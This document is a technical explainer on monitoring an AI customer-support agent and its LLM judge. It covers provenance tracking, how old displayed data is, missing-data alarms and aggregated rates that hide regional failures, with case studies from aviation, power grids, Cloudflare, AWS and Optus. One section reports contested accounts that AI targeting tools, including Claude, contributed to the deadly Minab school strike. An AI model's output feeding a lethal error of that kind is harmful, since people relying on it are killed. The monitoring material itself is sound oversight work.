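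Tracking slows ordinary database queries less. In *ProvSQL*, Sen, Maniu and Senellart (2025) found that it made queries on databases of several gigabytes take two to three times as long overall. A dashboard query that counts 2,000 verdicts should take a fraction of a second, so the retailer could easily accept the extra delay for the tile. *Learning Lineage Constraints for Data Science Operations* (2025) points out that the acceptable delay depends on the task. A programmer who wants a check after every edit needs the answer almost at once, while a check before a program goes into production can take much longer.

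*In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (2025) describes a method that keeps the origin of each record in memory, so engineers can look for problems while the data is still being prepared. The method also records what each step does to the columns, which gives detail about individual values without the overhead of tracking each one explicitly.

For agents, the record has to include what the model read and wrote. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the W3C standard to record each prompt and response, along with the model's name, provider and settings. The paper applies this to a planned system for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, where a language model helps choose how to print each layer. Each decision influences the next, so an error on one layer can spread to later ones. Engineers can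 use the record to trace a bad layer back to the prompt and data behind the decision.

Souza and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. It covers one use case, and the live link between the printer's sensors and the simulation was unfinished. The format can store the version history of models and tools, but the first implementation does not record it. A team that used that implementation for a judge would get most of the judge's details but would need to add the versions itself.

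When nobody has set up such recording in advance, software can try to reconstruct the lineage from an agent's log. *AgentTrails* (2026) turns the chronological log into a graph of which steps depended on which. The graphs revealed patterns in scientific agents' work that are hard to see in the raw log. The paper has no benchmark with known correct answers, so it can't measure how often the reconstructed connections are right. It also doesn't assess how well the method works on very long logs.

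Labour is harder to estimate than computing time. In Souza and colleagues' system, a programmer adds one line above each function and wraps the calls to the language model. For some of Leest and colleagues' participants, the software that scheduled their pipelines automatically produced graphs of their data flows. Someone still has to maintain the connections as the surrounding software changes. OpenLineage's *1.52.0* (2026) alone lists thirteen fixes. Tracing a number from one team's systems into another's also takes cooperation as well as code. One team in the focus groups said that mapping its dependencies might have to wait until it had dealt with more urgent gaps in its monitoring.

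### Does lineage help people find faults faster?

A graph of data flows probably makes it easier to trace a wrong number to its source, but the evidence from the focus groups is thin. Only two of the seven groups kept such graphs. One of them, at a bank, noticed a fall in the number of samples it was using, looked through the filters on its graph and found the one responsible. A participant said the problem "was obvious from the graph". A group without a graph, at a financial technology company, described "a pretty busy two weeks" of tracing false alarms back to a changed setting in the intake of source data.

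These accounts rely on people's memories and describe different faults at different companies. Leest and colleagues did not time anyone looking for the same fault with and without a graph, which would have measured the graph's benefit.

The other group with a graph was at the e-commerce company that had overlooked a faulty filter, apparently for months. The company may have built its graph after that. Even so, a graph is of little use until someone suspects a fault, because it looks just as tidy when a filter is wrong as when it is right.

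### Errors that survive a complete trace

The 1.0% could be wrong even if every field in the tile's record is accurate, because lineage can't establish that the judge's verdicts were right. It can still help a reader see why they might be wrong. In this case, the record lists the transcript as the judge's only input, so the reader can see that the judge isn't given the returns policy.

The same problem affects records of the agent's own work. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of lineage for agents, notes that the W3C standard has no direct way to express that a piece of evidence supports or contradicts a claim. The retailer's log might show that the agent opened the returns policy before it answered the customer, but someone would have to compare the two texts to find out whether the policy supports the answer.

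Lineage records also have gaps wherever data passes through an unreported step. An employee may correct a figure in a spreadsheet, or one job may pass data to another in memory without saving it to a table. Obuchowski and colleagues list direct transfers between jobs among the data flows that OpenLineage could not express before their proposal.

Recording tools can also have bugs that leave gaps in the lineage. Until July 2026, OpenLineage left out tables that a query mentioned only inside certain filters. If the retailer's query had kept only conversations whose customers appeared in a separate table of genuine accounts, that table could have been missing from the lineage, even though an error in it would change the failure rate. NewReleases' *OpenLineage/OpenLineage 1.47.0* describes an earlier bug that produced malformed storage addresses and "silently dropped all lineage events" for affected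 jobs.

Engineers can recover some of the missing steps afterwards. The tracing methods in Cui and Widom's *Lineage tracing for general data warehouse transformations* (2003) work even when nobody knows the internal structure of a processing step, but can use that structure when it is known. Such methods still need the step's inputs and outputs, which may not be recorded when someone types a correction into a spreadsheet.

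The retailer can check the tile's record for gaps by using it to recalculate the number. An engineer runs the stated version of the query on the stored verdicts for the stated period and compares the result with the number on the screen. Rerunning the judge instead could change the result, because it might grade some conversations differently the second time. If the result is 1.6% and the screen shows 1.0%, the record is missing some step between the verdicts and the screen.

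## Working out how old the displayed information is

The retailer's tile reads "updated 1 minute ago", but that is only its refresh time. The data is much older, because the 1.0% covers conversations that began yesterday. At ten in the morning, the newest of them is 10 hours old and the oldest is 34. If an engineer had given the agent a faulty prompt at eight o'clock that morning, the tile would still be green.

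### Radar images in the cockpit

Pilots of light aircraft have faced the same problem with weather displays. The radar images on these displays come from NEXRAD, the US network of ground-based weather radars. A service provider combines readings from many radars into one picture, called a mosaic, and transmits it to the aircraft. The screen shows the mosaic's age in minutes.

In 2012 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, warned pilots that the age shown on in-cockpit weather radar could mislead them. ATC Network's *NTSB issues safety alert to pilots on limitations of in-cockpit weather radar* reports that the age indicator gives the time when the provider created the mosaic radar image. The weather in the image is always older than that. According to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *NTSB warns of in-cockpit weather delays*, the difference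 can reach 15 or 20 minutes, though the NTSB considered gaps that long unusual.

The gaps were much smaller in the two fatal accidents the NTSB cited. On 19 December 2011, the pilot of a Piper Cherokee Six was diverting to avoid bad weather near Bryan, Texas. The last three radar images the pilot received should each have shown an age of one minute, but the conditions in them were six, seven and almost eight minutes old. The images should have shown the aircraft staying clear of the rain, but the aircraft flew into a developing shower and broke up, killing the pilot and four passengers.

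The other accident was the crash of a medical helicopter near Brownsville, Tennessee, in March 2010, which killed all three people on board. The pilot was finishing a 12-hour night shift and had told a colleague that there were about 18 minutes to get back to base ahead of a storm (Claims Journal, 2012). The storms were moving at 60 miles an hour, or a mile a minute (MemphisWeather.blog, 2010). At that speed, a radar image with data five minutes old shows the storm five miles behind its real position. If the pilot's estimate came from such an image, more than a quarter of the 18 minutes had already passed. The old data was at most part of the explanation. Werfelman (2012), in *Heading for Home*, reports that the NTSB named the pilot's decision to fly into weather that required flying by instruments as the probable cause.

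US government researchers Bass, Maciejewski and Reeves distinguish two delays in their poster *Weather Product Latency Versus Data Age Differences and Impacts on Aviation*. The first is product latency, the time between an image's timestamp and when someone views it, which users generally allow for. The second is the age of the data in the image, which fewer people consider.

One mosaic contains data of many ages because the radars do not scan in step. A scan takes several minutes, and some scanning patterns take longer than others. In a mosaic from 7 December 2017, the data was three to four minutes old over central Louisiana but more than 13 minutes old near where Arkansas, Louisiana and Texas meet. Later that hour, the age over part of Alabama fell from over six minutes to less than two when a radar in Mississippi delivered a new scan. No single age would have been right for the whole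 mosaic. The retailer would have the same problem if one region sent its logs hourly and another nightly.

### The arithmetic of a regular report

Suppose a report arrives D hours after the moment it describes, and a new one arrives every T hours. Each report's data is D hours old on arrival and D + T hours old just before the next report replaces it. The age rises steadily between those values, so it averages D + T/2. For example, the data in a daily report with a six-hour delay is 18 hours old on average and 30 hours old at worst.

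The same arithmetic applies to delays of minutes. Beringer and Ball (2004), in *The Effects of NEXRAD Graphical Data Resolution and Direct Weather Viewing*, noted that radar data was at least six to seven minutes old when it reached the cockpit and could be 12 to 14 minutes old before the next image arrived. In their flight simulator, each image was six minutes old when it arrived and was replaced six minutes later, so the average age of the displayed data was nine minutes.

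Researchers asked 32 pilots to fly towards Albuquerque while heavy rain moved in. Three groups had radar images made of blocks 8, 4 or 2 kilometres wide, and a fourth group had no radar. The images were equally old in all three radar groups, but pilots with 2-kilometre blocks took longer than those with 4-kilometre blocks to decide whether to continue. Half of the pilots with the sharpest images also flew within 10 miles of the rain, while nobody with the coarsest images came within 15 miles. Each group had only eight pilots, and those without radar also decided late, so the result is only suggestive. It is consistent with the worry that a detailed picture encourages people to use old data for decisions that need current data.

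The formula needs adjusting when a report covers a period instead of a moment. Suppose the retailer's new figure appears at six each morning and covers the previous day from midnight to midnight. The newest conversation it covers is then six hours old when the figure appears and 30 hours old when the next one replaces it. The oldest is 30 hours old when the figure appears and 54 hours old when it is replaced.

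Looking at the tile more often does not reduce these ages. *Age of Information Upon Decisions* (2018) proves that when people make decisions at random times using updates that pass through a queue, the average age of the data they use does not depend on how often they decide. Extra decisions are as likely as the others to fall just after an update or long after one. The manager could see newer data by always looking just after six in the morning, but would still learn nothing about today's conversations.

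### Why faster updates can make a display older

Sending updates more often can make the displayed information older. Network researchers study this problem using a measure called the age of information. In *Age of Information*, Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020) define it as t − u(t), where t is the current time and u(t) is the timestamp of the freshest update received so far. The age rises steadily and drops each time a fresher update arrives.

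In 2012 Kaul, Yates and Gruteser calculated the average age for updates that wait in a queue. In their simplest model, updates arrive at random at an average rate λ, and a server processes them in order at an average rate μ, with random processing times. The load, ρ = λ/μ, is the share of the time that the server is busy. As long as ρ is below 1, the average age is:

Δ = (1/μ) × (1 + 1/ρ + ρ²/(1 − ρ))

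The 1 in the brackets is for the processing time, 1/ρ is for the gaps between updates, and the last term is for the wait in the queue. More frequent updates shorten the gaps but lengthen the queue.

Suppose the retailer sends conversations to its judge in batches throughout the day, and each batch takes ten minutes to grade on average. The formula gives these ages:

| Average time between batches | Share of time the judge is busy | Average age of the freshest result |
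|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 10% | 110 minutes |
| 40 minutes | 25% | 51 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 50% | 35 minutes |
| 12 minutes | 83% | 64 minutes |
| 11 minutes | 91% | 112 minutes |

Sending a batch every 11 minutes leaves the manager with slightly older results than sending one every 100 minutes. At 11-minute intervals, the judge is almost always busy, so each new batch waits behind earlier ones and is already old when its result appears. The average age is lowest with a batch roughly every 19 minutes, a load of about 0.53, which leaves the judge idle almost half the time. An engineer trying to get the most work out of the judge would choose a much higher load.

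Real schedules are usually more regular than this model assumes, which shortens the queue. The retailer could also wait for the judge to finish each batch, then send a new one containing the latest conversations. If every batch took exactly ten minutes, the average age would be 15 minutes, the same as D + T/2 when D and T are both ten minutes.

Another option is to discard a waiting batch when a newer one arrives. This works for an indicator that needs only the latest reading, such as whether the agent is responding at all, but for a daily failure rate, each discarded batch reduces coverage. Interrupting a batch the judge has already started is riskier. Yates and colleagues show that when processing times are constant and interruptions are very frequent, few updates finish and the age of the information grows without limit.

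### Carrying event times through the calculation

A derived indicator can combine sources of very different ages, so its age has to come from the original events. The retailer's engineers can work it out as follows:

1. Store the time of each event, such as when a conversation began. The time when its log arrived or a program processed it is a separate field.
2. Whenever a program filters, groups or counts rows, have it pass on the oldest and newest event times among the rows it used.
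3. Whenever a program joins two sources, keep a separate pair of times for each.
4. If a source has no event times, pass on "unknown" and never fill the gap with the current time.
5. On the screen, subtract the stored times from the current time, so that the displayed age keeps growing if an earlier program stops.

The third step matters for the tile that lists promised refunds not yet paid, because the tile joins conversations with payment records and is only as current as the source whose data ends earlier. If the payment records stopped arriving three days ago, refunds paid since then would appear unpaid, even if the newest conversation were only minutes old.

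The failure-rate tile also relies on human labels. Suppose the retailer chose the judge's cut-off score of 0.5 three weeks ago, after comparing the judge with people's labels for 200 conversations from the week before. At ten in the morning, the times behind the tile are:

| Part of the tile | Latest processing | Age of the underlying conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts | 4 hours ago | 10 to 34 hours |
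| Human labels behind the cut-off score | 3 weeks ago | 21 to 28 days |
| Number on the screen | 1 minute ago | Both of the above |

Merging the two ranges into "10 hours to 28 days" would be accurate but not very useful, because the verdicts determine which day the 1.0% describes, while the labels are the evidence that a flagged conversation is really a failure. A new type of question last week could have made the judge less accurate without affecting the first range. Evidence from customers, such as a disputed charge, may arrive even later.

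### Setting a limit on age

How old the displayed data can acceptably be depends on how fast the system can change. Yates and colleagues point out that for some stable systems, the error from using old data levels off as the data ages, while for unstable ones it grows exponentially. A support agent can behave much the same for weeks and then change within seconds when someone edits its prompt.

The retailer can base its limit on how much harm it will accept before it fixes a fault. With 100,000 conversations a day, the agent handles about 4,170 an hour. If a bad prompt raised the true failure rate from 1% to 10%, it would cause about 375 extra failures an hour. A retailer that would accept no more than 1,000 extra failures would have 2 hours and 40 minutes to notice the fault and fix it. If restoring the old prompt takes 40 minutes, the fault has to show up on the dashboard within two hours.

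The current tile is far too slow for that. A bad prompt installed at noon would first affect the figure at six the next morning, after about 6,750 extra failures. Even with a perfect judge, the tile would then show only about 5.5%, because half the day's conversations came before the change.

Grading each hour's conversations within the following hour would meet the two-hour limit, but 2,000 graded conversations a day is only about 83 an hour. If the failure rate jumped to 10%, an hourly sample would contain around eight failures instead of one, which someone might well notice. A rise to 2% would produce fewer than two, which could easily happen by chance. The retailer could use the hourly figure to catch sudden large changes and keep the daily one for smaller changes.

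A limit in hours is not enough if the agent has changed since the data was collected. If an engineer installed a new prompt at nine this morning, yesterday's conversations are evidence only about the old prompt. The dashboard can compare the time of the newest event with the time of the agent's last change and label the figure "previous version" until new conversations have been graded. Similarly, replacing the judge immediately makes the old comparison with human labels out of date.

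### The strike on a school in Minab

Some records stay in use for years after the facts they describe have changed. According to press reports, such a record led to one of the deadliest errors of the 2026 war in Iran. The role of AI in that error is contested.

On 28 February, the first day of the US and Israeli attack, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. A local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils. UN investigators counted 157, including 123 children, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. The US military was using the Maven Smart System, AI-enabled software from Palantir that combines intelligence and helps staff plan strikes. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that Maven helped the attackers strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours.

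The school had once been part of a neighbouring Iranian naval base, but a wall had separated the two since 2015, according to a Washington Post analysis of satellite images, republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) summarises a preliminary finding, reported by the New York Times in March, that US forces had used coordinates from a military intelligence database that still listed the school as part of the base.

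More recent information was available. An analyst noted the change in 2019, but in a tool that had no link to the target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited by The Decoder. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) describes a December 2025 satellite image of the separate school with people in front of it. If these reports are right, a "last reviewed" date on the entry could have misled staff in the same way as a refresh time, because a recent review did not mean anyone had used a recent image.

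Accounts conflict on AI's part in the error. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that human error was more probable. The newspaper also reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. The Decoder, however, reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people working with outdated information.

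By September, Bloomberg was reporting a different emphasis from officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. Erfan (2026) writes in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* that they cited flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. The two explanations are compatible, because people may have left the database out of date and reliance on software may have removed a check that would have exposed the error.

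The main official finding so far comes from a UN fact-finding mission, which reported on 17 September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, summarises the mission's conclusion as an indiscriminate attack caused by a reckless failure to verify the target, but thinks the mission could have argued more convincingly. The US State Department said it did not consider the report credible.

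In July, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) cited three sources who said military leaders had not ordered the usual intelligence review. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November, so the public cannot tell what Maven displayed about the site, or whether the people who approved the strike could see how old the information was.

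## Telling the absence of problems from the absence of data

Suppose the retailer's judge crashes overnight and grades none of yesterday's conversations. Nobody then knows how the agent performed, and the dashboard should make that plain. Depending on how engineers wrote the software, the manager could see any of these instead:

| What the software does without new verdicts | What the manager sees |
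|---|---|
| It sends an alarm when the judge flags too many conversations, and the judge flags none | No alarm |
| It keeps the last figure it received | A green tile reading 1.0% |
| It divides zero flagged conversations by the planned 2,000 | A green tile reading 0.0% |
| It turns the tile amber if the rate is above 2% and green otherwise, and a blank rate is not above 2% | A green tile with no number |

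All of these could pass for a good day, and the 0.0% looks like an improvement.

### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003 a power failure spread from northern Ohio across the northeastern United States and Ontario, cutting off electricity to about 50 million people. It started on the lines of FirstEnergy, a utility whose operators had been working without alarms for about an hour and a half and did not know it.

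Operators can't watch every line and power station at once, so control-room software reads the measurements and raises an alarm when something important changes. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, FirstEnergy's last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. The alarm program then apparently got stuck on a single event, while new readings piled up and overflowed the program's memory. Most of the other software still worked. The operators could have found accurate readings by searching their screens one by one, but without alarms they had no reason to do so.

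At 14:41 the server that ran the alarm program failed, and a backup took over automatically. The program transferred to the backup while still frozen, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Each failure automatically paged the IT staff, who restarted the main server by 15:08. The startup checks showed every expected process running, including the alarm program, but it was still stuck. The IT staff did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving or tell them that the servers had failed.

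*August 14, 2003, Blackout*, a report by NERC, the North American power industry's reliability organisation, lists the lack of any check on the alarm program as a cause of the blackout. Without a check, the support staff had no sign of trouble for at least 40 minutes, until the second server failed at 14:54, and then they knew only that a server was down. They learned of the trouble with the alarms at 15:42, when an operator told them that nothing seemed to be updating and that the company had "something seriously sick".

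While both servers were down, the paper charts in the control room also stopped updating. They kept scrolling, but their pens drew a flat line at the last valid reading. Investigators found no sign that anyone noticed. The alarm printer's silence was another clue, because on a typical day it would have printed scores of routine alarms in that time.

During that silence, three of FirstEnergy's main lines touched overgrown trees and shut off, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. The first was carrying only 44% of its rated load. Each loss pushed more power onto the lines that remained.

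People outside the control room noticed signs of trouble. American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility that shared one of the lines, called at 14:32 to say that the line had briefly shut off. FirstEnergy had no record of it. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from equipment at the site, and the FirstEnergy operator answered that there had been no alarms and so there was no problem. AEP's staff then dismissed their own recordings as a "fluke". From 15:35, power plants, including the Perry nuclear plant, reported voltage spikes. Perry's operator said "I know something ain't right". FirstEnergy's operators began to suspect a fault on somebody else's system.

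Like the crew at Three Mile Island, they used the failed indicator to judge the evidence against it. But outside reports can also be wrong. At 15:45 a tree-trimming crew reported a fault but named the wrong line, and an operator could see that power was still flowing on that line.

### The regional operator's missing picture

The Midwest ISO (MISO), which oversaw the reliability of the regional grid, should have provided a second check. It received accurate data from FirstEnergy all afternoon. One of its main tools was a state estimator, a program that calculates voltages and power flows across the whole grid from partial measurements and a model of which lines are connected. Another program then uses the results to calculate which lines would overload if one more failed.

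The state estimator was ineffective from 12:15 to 16:04. If the model lists a dead line as live, no set of flows can fit both the model and the measurements, so the calculation fails or returns a result with a large error. This happened at 12:15 because nobody had linked the status of one line to the model. An analyst corrected the entry and got a good result by 13:00, but had turned off the timer that ran the program every five minutes and forgot to turn it back on before going to lunch.

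Someone discovered the mistake at about 14:40. By then a second line, Stuart-Atlanta, which was outside MISO's area, had shut off, but the model still listed it as live. When an engineer named this line as the likely cause, a MISO operator wrongly replied that it was in service. The engineer spent another 20 minutes looking for a solution with the wrong status, until a call to PJM, the neighbouring coordinator, established that the line was out.

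The bad line data made the estimator fail visibly, so people looked for the cause, but the disabled timer produced no error for an hour and a half. MISO's other tool, which monitored selected groups of lines, produced false results with no sign of failure. It took line outages from a database that some companies updated only once a day, so it counted FirstEnergy's first lost line as still in service. NERC found that with current data, the tool would have identified the danger as early as 15:10.

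FirstEnergy's operators knew by about 15:45 that they had lost lines, but they never declared an emergency. Twenty minutes later a fourth major line shut off and the failure spread beyond Ohio. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before then could have averted the blackout. A working alarm would have given the operators an hour to act instead of 20 minutes. They might not have used the extra time well, because they had no simulator training or other formal preparation for emergencies.

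A later reliability standard, WECC's *TOP-010-1*, requires grid operators to have a monitor that notifies the operators themselves when the alarm processor fails. Paging the IT department, as happened in 2003, would not meet this requirement.

### A missing bot score stored as zero

On 18 November 2025, output from one of Cloudflare's AI models was missing, and other software acted on a number that appeared in its place. Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for many websites, and the model estimates whether each request comes from a person or a bot. Its documented scores run from 1 (almost certainly automated) to 99 (almost certainly human). Customers can write rules that use the score, for example to block every request that scores below 30.

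Prince (2025) explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* how the bot-detection model failed. The model uses certain traits of a request, called features, to make a prediction, and it depends on a file that lists them. A database query generates a new file every few minutes. At 11:05 UTC engineers changed the database's permissions, and the query began returning duplicate rows. These pushed the file past the 200 features that the software could load, and the bot-detection module failed.

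Cloudflare was then moving its customers to a new version of its proxy, the software that handles each request. On the new version, the failure produced error pages that every visitor could see. The old version returned no errors but gave all traffic a bot score of zero.

Zero is outside the scale, and the documentation defines it as "Not computed". But the field that customers use in their rules, Cloudflare's *cf.bot_management.score*, is a plain number, so a rule that blocked scores below 30 would have blocked everyone. Prince confirms that customers with such rules would have seen many false positives, but doesn't say how many people were turned away. Customers whose rules ignored the score saw no effect.

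Cloudflare's traffic display groups the zeros separately, so a person reading it could have recognised them as missing scores. A rule could exclude them only if its author had started the score range at 1.

The retailer's judge, by contrast, gives worse conversations higher scores. Scores run from 0 to 1, and 0.5 or more counts as a failure. If a program stored missing scores as zero, those conversations would count as sound, and the dashboard would show no failures if the judge was down all day.

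Cloudflare wrote in *Code Orange* (2025) that the proxy should have let traffic through with "a passable classification". Under the new procedure in its 2026 follow-up, the software keeps using the old file if it cannot read a new one, and Cloudflare lets the traffic through if there is no old file. This is a sensible way to keep websites running, but it makes the fault harder to notice because a score from an old file looks the same as a score from a current one. Anyone monitoring the model would need a separate indicator for the age of its file.

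### Status pages and what they depend on

Cloudflare's public status page also misled some of the company's engineers. It went down during the outage, although another company hosted it and it had no dependencies on Cloudflare. The failure was a coincidence, but they took it as a sign that an attacker was targeting both the page and Cloudflare's systems.

The team had other reasons to suspect an attack. The database was only partly updated, so each new file could be good or bad depending on which part the query ran on, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Internal faults rarely behave like that. The first errors appeared at 11:28, and by 13:37 the team was confident that the file had caused them. Prince doesn't estimate how much the status page contributed to that two-hour delay.

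Amazon had the opposite problem on 28 February 2017, when its storage service S3 failed in Northern Virginia. An employee had mistyped a command and removed too many servers. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, staff updated the public health dashboard through a console that depended on S3. From 9:37 to 11:37 a.m., they could not change the status of any individual service, so they posted updates on Twitter and in a banner on the page.

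Amazon has since made the console run across several regions. Hosting a status page separately from the service it reports on is still the better design, because a page that shares the service's faults is least reliable when people need it. But a separate page can fail for reasons of its own, so it needs a monitor too. Cloudflare's engineers would have had less reason to suspect an attack if they could have seen why their status page was down.

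Even an outside service may depend on the infrastructure whose failures it reports. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Downdetector, a website that tracks outages, appeared to have connection problems because of the Cloudflare failure. ThousandEyes (2025), a company that sells outside monitoring, recorded errors from many Cloudflare-dependent services within minutes. The error codes suggested a fault in the servers' processing rather than in the network. That would have been useful to the engineers, though ThousandEyes revised its analysis after Cloudflare published the cause.

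### Making a dead monitor look dead

The first remedy is a heartbeat, a signal that a working program sends at regular intervals so that its absence is a warning. Many teams that use Prometheus, an open-source monitoring tool, have an alarm that is always on. Prometheus Operator's *Watchdog* explains that this alarm travels through the whole alerting system to an outside service, which notifies someone if the alarm stops arriving. The outside service matters because a broken alerting system can't report its own failure.

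A heartbeat proves only that the parts it passes through are working. PromLabs' *End-to-End Watchdog Alerts* gives the constant 1 as the condition for the Watchdog alarm. The alarm would keep firing if the retailer's judge crashed, because it does not use the judge's data. Every monitor needs deliberate tests, and the retailer could test the judge by sending it a conversation with a known failure every hour and checking that the judge flags it.

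Ordinary results can also serve as a rough heartbeat. If the judge normally flags 1% of conversations, the chance that it flags none of n conversations is 0.99ⁿ. At 83 conversations an hour, the chance of an hour without a flag is about 43%, so one such hour is no reason to suspect a fault. The chance of no flags in 690 conversations, which take a little over eight hours, is below one in a thousand. After a run that long, either the agent has improved a great deal or the judge has stopped working, and someone should find out which.

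Next, the software needs an "unknown" state. The retailer's program should check that a valid rate exists before comparing it with 2%, and return "unknown" if there isn't one. It should store a missing score as an empty value or in a separate field, never as a number that a later program might add up or compare. Every later program must also handle the unknown state explicitly, or the last one may still display it as green. The display's designer should decide the state's appearance and wording.

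Old values should expire. According to Prometheus' *Querying basics*, a query uses the newest reading from the past five minutes by default, and returns nothing if there is none. When a monitored program stops supplying a series of readings, Prometheus marks the series as stale and stops returning a value for it, even if five minutes haven't passed. But some programs put their own timestamps on readings, and their last value can remain for the full five minutes.

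The expiry time has to suit the schedule for collecting readings. Robust Perception advises collecting them at least about every two minutes, because with longer gaps a single failed collection could make a healthy series disappear. The retailer's daily figure is due at six in the morning, so the tile could switch to "unknown" at seven, which leaves an hour for delays.

Dashboards should show coverage counts beside every rate, because the judge can fail on part of a sample. Suppose it grades 1,400 of the 2,000 sampled conversations, flags 14 of them and returns an error on the other 600. The tile still shows 1.0%. If the judge would have passed all 600, the rate for the full sample would be 14 out of 2,000, or 0.7%. If it would have flagged them all, the rate would be 614 out of 2,000, or 30.7%. The true rate is probably near the lower end, unless the judge fails mainly on long, complicated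 conversations, where the agent may also do worst. If the tile showed "14 flagged, 1,400 graded, 2,000 sampled, 100,000 handled", the manager could see that 600 grades were missing and investigate.

The last of those numbers should come from a separate source, such as the chat service's own count of conversations. If the retailer took it from the logs and one region's logs stopped arriving, that region's conversations would disappear from both the total and the sample.

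Finally, the retailer can run an outside probe, a program that poses as a customer and asks the agent a question every few minutes. The probe should run on another company's network and send its warnings without going through the retailer's systems. It can show that customers are getting answers, and can check a few answers against known facts. It can't estimate the failure rate for real customers, because they ask about far more than the probe does.

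### When missing data should raise an alarm

A dashboard can remove old values without alerting anyone that new data has stopped arriving. A Prometheus alert that fires when replies take more than two seconds will not fire if there are no readings, because the query has nothing to compare. Teams have to write a separate alert for missing data.

Grafana, a widely used tool for dashboards and alerts, lets teams choose what happens when a query returns no data at all:

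| Setting | What happens to the alert | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No Data (the default) | Grafana sends a separate "no data" alert | It lacks some of the original alert's labels, so it may need its own delivery rules |
| Alerting | Every existing alert starts firing | People may look for a fault in the agent when only the monitor has failed |
| Normal | Every alert returns to normal | A dead monitor looks healthy |
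| Keep Last State | Every alert stays as it was | A healthy status can outlast the data behind it |

Keeping the last state prevents a burst of alerts during short gaps in the data, but Grafana warns against relying on it alone where strict monitoring is critical.

These settings do not apply when only some of the data disappears. Suppose an alert is firing because replies in two regions take three seconds, and then one region stops reporting. According to Grafana's *Stale alert instances*, the software by default leaves that region's alert unchanged for two checks. It then changes the alert to normal, sends a message that the problem is resolved and removes the alert from the screen, even though the region's servers may have stopped working entirely. Grafana attaches the reason "MissingSeries" to the alert, but the person on call will see it only if the team has included it in the message.

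This behaviour makes sense because cloud systems add and remove servers all day as demand changes. If every removed server set off an alarm, people would soon learn to ignore them. The retailer therefore has to decide which data it always expects. A daily failure rate should always arrive, so its absence should set off an alarm, but a temporary server that shuts down at night is expected to stop reporting and needs no alarm.

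Grafana's guide also explains how to replace missing results with zero when missing data is not a problem. This suits a count of rare errors if a heartbeat confirms that the program is running and the program creates a record only when an error occurs. For the retailer's failure rate, the same replacement would produce the false 0.0%.

The guide suggests finding regions that have stopped reporting with a query that lists every region with data in the past 24 hours but none in the past ten minutes. Nobody has to maintain a list of regions, but a region drops out of the results after a day without data. If the Portuguese service stopped sending data on Friday evening and nobody acted on the alarm, the alarm would clear on Saturday evening with the data still missing. Checking against a fixed list of the regions the retailer serves would keep the alarm on until someone restored the data or took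 the region off the list.

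## Finding failures that totals and averages hide

A fixed list of regions shows which ones have stopped reporting. It doesn't help when a region reports on time but is failing, because the tile combines that region's failures with other regions' results.

Suppose one region accounts for 3% of the retailer's conversations, and a bad translation of the returns policy raises its failure rate from 1% to 21%. For simplicity, assume the judge makes no mistakes. The region handles 3,000 conversations a day, so its failures rise from 30 to 630. The other 97,000 conversations still produce 970 failures, so the total rate rises from 1.0% to 1.6%. The tile stays green because it turns amber only at 2%. More than a third of the region's conversations would have to fail before the total rate reached that threshold.

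The manager might still notice the move to 1.6%, but the figure comes from a sample of 2,000 and varies by chance. The standard error measures how large that variation typically is. For the difference between two daily samples, it is:

√(0.010 × 0.990 / 2,000 + 0.016 × 0.984 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0036

The standard error of the difference is 0.36 percentage points, so the rise of 0.6 points is about 1.7 standard errors. Analysts commonly want at least two before they treat a change as real, because chance alone produces a difference that large about one time in twenty. A comparison with a long-run average is more sensitive. If the rate had been steady at 1.0% for months, 32 flags instead of the usual 20 would be a rise of 2.7 standard errors, but the manager still wouldn't know where to look.

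Counting the region's failures separately makes the increase clear. About 60 of the 2,000 sampled conversations come from there, and the expected number of failures among them rises from 0.6 to 12.6. At the old failure rate, five or more failures would occur by chance on only about one day in 3,000.

### Emergency calls at Optus

On 18 September 2025, national figures hid a regional failure of Australia's emergency number, Triple Zero (000). James reports in *Early warnings not heeded in deadly triple-zero outage* that over almost 14 hours, 455 of 605 emergency calls through Optus, the country's second-largest carrier, failed to connect. James links the outage to two deaths.

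Optus had asked its contractor Nokia to upgrade 18 firewalls, which filter traffic between parts of a network. The first 15 upgrades went well. For the sixteenth, in South Australia, an Optus engineer decided to isolate the equipment as a precaution. Isolating it is safe only if someone diverts the traffic first, but the 2022 procedure that Nokia chose did not automatically include that step.

Nokia locked the gateway shortly after midnight. Ordinary calls failed briefly until phones registered on other gateways. Each emergency call needed a new registration attempt, and TelSoc's *News and Events* explains that these attempts repeatedly failed. Only 84 emergency calls took another path within Optus, and 66 connected through a competitor's network.

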